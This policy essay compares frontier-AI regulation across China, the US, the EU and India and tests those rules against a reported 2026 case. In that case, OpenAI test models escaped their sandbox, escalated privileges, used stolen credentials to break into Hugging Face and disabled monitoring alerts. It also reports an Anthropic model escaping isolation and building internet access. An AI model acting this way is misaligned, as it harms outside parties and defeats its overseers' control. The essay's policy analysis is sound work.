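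Officials have moved closer to supporting a comprehensive AI law but have not set a date for one. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a senior legislator, Zhou Guangquan, saw no immediate urgency and was reluctant to copy the EU's approach. In May 2026 the State Council called for faster work on comprehensive legislation in its annual plan. In its own plan, published the same day, the legislature committed only to research and drafting, with deliberation if circumstances allowed.

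In China, a scholars' draft can lead to a law fairly quickly, as it did with the privacy statute. Scholars led by Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University produced a draft in 2019, Zhang took part in the whole legislative process, and the legislature adopted the law in 2021. But more than three years after scholars produced their first draft AI law, the government has still not published its own.

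## What does the record imply for regulating frontier models?

The narrow rules in China and India cover harms that reach the public, such as a fake video or a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, can cause those harms too, but many specialists worry more about other harms. A frontier model might help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. It might act against its developer's instructions in ways that people cannot stop, which researchers call loss of control. It might also do damage inside the lab, because developers use new models for coding and research before releasing them.

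### What China's rules cover

China's generative AI measures apply when a company offers a service to the public, and they exempt models that stay in-house. The other rules on services also apply at that point, so they cover frontier risks mostly incidentally. Chinese officials have described these risks in some detail in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, but that document is advisory.

| Risk | Binding AI rules | Framework 2.0 (advice only) |
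|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Providers must act on illegal content, but the 31 risks they test for do not include help with hacking | Lists AI-assisted attacks as a risk |
| Help with biological weapons | The same, with no weapons test | Names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises keeping sensitive weapons data out of training |
| Loss of control | No specific duty on providers of services | Warns that AI could escape human control, and advises emergency stops |
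| Use inside laboratories | Ethics committees review projects | Covers development as well as use |

TC260, the standards committee behind the tests for generative AI, published the framework in September 2025 with China's national computer emergency team. The framework warns of loss of control, but it is advisory, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Five months earlier, the national standard for generative AI, which companies test against, had dropped a clause on this risk that covered models that deceive people or copy themselves.

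Chinese regulators have a little time. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, independent assessments put the leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. If a danger first appears in an American laboratory, Chinese officials have a few months' warning, as long as the American company discloses it.

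### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computer systems so that it could measure their full ability. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

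The models found an unknown flaw in that service. They gave themselves wider permissions and moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. Then they used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI first said the models were looking for the answers to the test. METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored it.

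Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A rule that applies only after public launch would not have covered it, however strict.

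An earlier sign came in April, when an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, escaped from an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to. It then built a route to the wider internet, which the challenge had not required. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

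### Which rule would have applied before release?

The table shows whether each measure would have applied to OpenAI's prototype during the test if it had been in force there. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, was in force there.

| Measure | Would it have applied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | No | They cover only services to the public |
| American testing order of June 2026 | No | It is voluntary, and the tests come before a release |
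| EU AI Act | Probably not | It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market |
| China's ethics review measures | Yes | A committee reviews the project before it starts |
| California's SB 53 | In part | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes, if training cost over 100 million dollars | Duties began before training |

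An ethics committee could have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed and who was monitoring the test, though it could not have found a software flaw that nobody knew about. But OpenAI would have appointed the committee's members, and China's ethics measures are general enough that a committee might have approved the test without asking either question.

SB 1047 would have required more of developers. Before training a model, they would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other requirements that the later law dropped, including yearly outside audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Under SB 1047, a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of serious harm could have counted as an incident, so the state might have learned of the earlier escapes before July.

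Even so, a shutdown switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

A rule that fitted this case would apply whenever a company tests a model for dangerous abilities with its safeguards off. It would require the company to isolate the test, monitor it independently and report any escape, even a harmless one. No binding AI rule in China, India, South Korea, the EU or the United States appears to require all of this.

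### Four premises

Supporters of successive rules assume four things: people notice harm while it is still small, governments can correct mistakes, someone identifiable is responsible, and regulators learn from each rule. If all four hold, a rough rule now is better than a careful one in three years. Most of them hold fairly well for deepfakes, but only some hold for frontier risks.

#### Do people notice harm early?

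People noticed deepfakes almost at once, as the quick complaints about Zao showed, although private abuse such as the trade in fake nude images on Telegram took longer to surface. But each image harmed a limited number of people, and the total harm grew slowly enough for a government to respond.

A model that could help someone build a biological weapon may cause no visible harm before a disaster. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model is harmless and that it carries a 0.5 per cent chance each month of contributing to a disaster. Even if the model is dangerous, the chance of a year without a disaster is 0.995¹², or about 94 per cent. After a quiet year, the regulator should lower its estimate that the model is dangerous only from 50 per cent to about 48.5 per cent (0.94 ÷ 1.94). A year without complaints about a deepfake app would be much stronger evidence of safety, because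 a harmful app would probably have drawn some.

Loss of control falls in between. The Hugging Face attack did real but not catastrophic damage to an outside company, so it gave governments the kind of early warning that successive rules depend on. People disagree about whether small failures will keep coming before large ones. They have so far, but a more capable model might be better at hiding what it does. California says in its complaint against OpenAI that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

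Governments can make these risks easier to see. Liu, writing about robots, proposes measuring how well officials can observe a technology by how often companies report, how long reports take to arrive and what share of uses they cover. These measures also work for frontier models. SB 53's 15-day limit for reports is reasonable, but its coverage is so narrow that the largest known escape fell outside it.

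#### Can governments correct mistakes?

Even after a platform takes down a deepfake and a court awards compensation, copies survive and the victim's reputation doesn't fully recover. But a rule issued the next year can still protect later victims, and a ministry can change a bad rule.

Some mistakes with frontier models would be permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and no later rule can recall those copies. The same is true if a thief takes the weights of a closed model. Amending a rule also could not undo an epidemic that a model had helped cause.

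A rule that is too strict also does harm that nobody can fully reverse, because a delayed model might have found software flaws before criminals did or helped a patient who could not wait. But a developer can launch a delayed model later, and nobody can withdraw one that has been published. This is a reason to make the first rule stricter where the possible harm is irreversible, and to relax it as evidence comes in. China has mostly done the opposite, starting with light duties and adding more later, except on political content.

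#### Is it clear who is responsible?

People who post deepfakes are often anonymous, which is why China and India regulate apps and platforms. Responsibility for frontier models is easier to trace, because only a small number of companies train them and regulators know which ones. Once OpenAI had recognised that the attack on Hugging Face came from its own test, it was clear whose models were involved.

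Hugging Face did not know for days who had attacked it. A less open developer might have kept quiet. Responsibility also gets harder to assign when one company trains a model, another modifies it and a third runs it as an agent. Liu describes a similar problem with robots, where the company that controls the technology may be far from the people it affects.

The short list of developers may also grow. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators have relied on the enormous cost of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. If companies can reach the frontier by cheaper methods, regulators will have more of them to watch.

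#### Do regulators learn?

The CAC learned a good deal from years of filings and meetings with companies, but it did not always apply those lessons. It had a technical standard ready for the labelling rule but not for the later companion rule.

To learn about frontier models, regulators need access to evidence that developers hold. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", redacted messages and its own blog posts, CyberScoop reports. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep sharing information with his office. Both accounts may be true, since a company can publish a great deal and still withhold what an investigator wants.

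METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists its questions, which include whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI worked with METR and another research group, Redwood Research, on this case, though it was not required to.

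The United States already has some of the regular contact with developers that Sheehan recommends, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models for security risks.

### Three American measures

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so its rules for frontier models come from states and from the president.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal order |
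|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed on 2 June 2026 |
| Main requirement | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Similar, plus registration with the state | None; developers may let the government test powerful models 30 days before release |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Not part of the testing programme |
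| Who can update the details | The legislature, on officials' recommendations | The regulator | The president |
| Highest penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 3 million dollars for repeat violations | None |

The comparison of the two state laws follows Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

SB 53 supports the case for regulating iteratively. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he considers it strong but the work unfinished. Whether this approach succeeds depends on what evidence the state receives.

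In the Hugging Face case, the answer was very little. *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), written for a California Assembly committee, gives the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, and the model must have done something such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The attack on Hugging Face was such a cyberattack, but the damage was far below a billion dollars.

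KQED reports that developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to produce such deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that this exception did not apply, but developers are unlikely to report promptly if their duty to do so depends on such an argument.

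Even where SB 53 applies, it leaves a lot to the developer. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises it for requiring companies to disclose their intentions without banning any release or requiring real-time monitoring. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The full duties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. For these developers, the maximum penalty for one violation is no more than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

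An earlier version of the RAISE Act went further than SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill because it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York's governor then negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The act remains stronger than SB 53 in its shorter reporting deadline and the regulator's power to write rules.

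The federal order was weakened in the same way. An earlier version asked for 90 days of testing before release. President Trump cancelled its signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Thirty days is enough to run many tests but leaves little time to fix a serious fault. A company in a hurry can also decline.

### Designs that do not wait for harm

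#### Broad statutes with delegated detail

A legislature can pass a general duty once and let an agency fill in and revise the details, as the RAISE Act does for frontier models. If New York's regulator finds after January that companies read "safety incident" too narrowly, it could clarify the term by rule, within the limits of the statute, while California would need a new bill to do the same.

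The arrangement is fast only if the agency does its part on time. The EU's high-risk duties were delayed by 16 months, partly because the standards were late. The arrangement also needs some protection against hasty rules. India's ministry used its delegated power to impose three-hour takedown deadlines that were not in its draft.

#### Thresholds updated on a schedule

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 computing operations in training, and SB 53's threshold is 10^26. A 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked on his first day in office, also used 10^26. Training operations are easy to count, and their number is known before anyone tests the model, so a company can tell in advance whether the law will cover it.

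But training compute is an increasingly poor measure of ability. A hypothetical model whose pretraining used 8 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's rules but not California's. If the company then used another 3 × 10^25 to train it to reason step by step, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold in California's SB 53, which counts later training as well. If the company then ran 1,000 copies together on one task for a day, the group might be able to do far more than a single copy, but the training total would not change.

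Caputo anticipated this in early 2025 and also warned that the EU's statute covers "models" when agents and larger systems might become the main source of risk. The Commission must keep its threshold current, and California officials are to recommend changes to their legislature every year from 2027. Annual updates are quick for a legislature, but METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which implies roughly tenfold growth between reviews.

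#### Capability triggers

Under a capability trigger, duties begin when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. The duties can then apply regardless of how much computing power the company used or whether it plans a release. This design fits the Hugging Face case best because OpenAI was measuring the ability that would have triggered the duties.

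Developers must switch off safeguards to find out what a model can really do, and OpenAI's models escaped during such a test. A law with capability triggers would therefore need safety requirements for the tests.

Most triggers are now promises that companies make in their own policies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish these policies, but Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version. The law does require companies to justify any material change. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain limits, according to KQED. The EU's trigger is firmer because the Commission itself can decide that a model has high-impact capabilities.

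#### Codes of practice

Experts can rewrite a code of practice much faster than legislators can amend a statute. The main example is the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Caputo notes that its drafters were already using it to deal with the gap between "models" and "systems". A code works best when it is the easiest way to comply with a binding duty, as in the EU. Without such a duty, the companies that most need a code are the most likely to refuse it.

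#### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, which forces them to look at it again. Ojanen and colleagues list these clauses among the methods for keeping legislation up to date. California's 2019 law on election deepfakes had one, and the legislature extended the law by four years. No major law on frontier models appears to include one, and China's "interim" measures have no end date.

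A useful law with an expiry date can lapse by neglect. In September 2025, during a budget dispute, the US Congress let a law expire that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks, then revived it only temporarily. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring a published evaluation well before the expiry date and keeping the old rule in force until they vote.

#### Licensed private regulators

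Some American scholars and policymakers have proposed that governments license private organisations to set and check detailed safety requirements, while officials set the goals and supervise the organisations. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have applied this approach to AI and given certified developers some protection in court, but it stalled. The approach does not seem to be in force for frontier models anywhere.

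The nearest working example is the EU's system of "notified bodies", private firms that governments authorise to check products such as medical devices. They can hire specialists at market salaries and add staff as demand grows, but the manufacturers they check also choose and pay them. TÜV Rheinland, a German body, certified the French company PIP for years while PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

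Licensed inspectors of frontier models would face the same temptation to go easy on their clients, and losing a client would be expensive because there are only a few developers. A government could assign inspectors itself and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also give them a legal right to enter laboratories and read internal logs, which METR lacked when it investigated OpenAI's agents.
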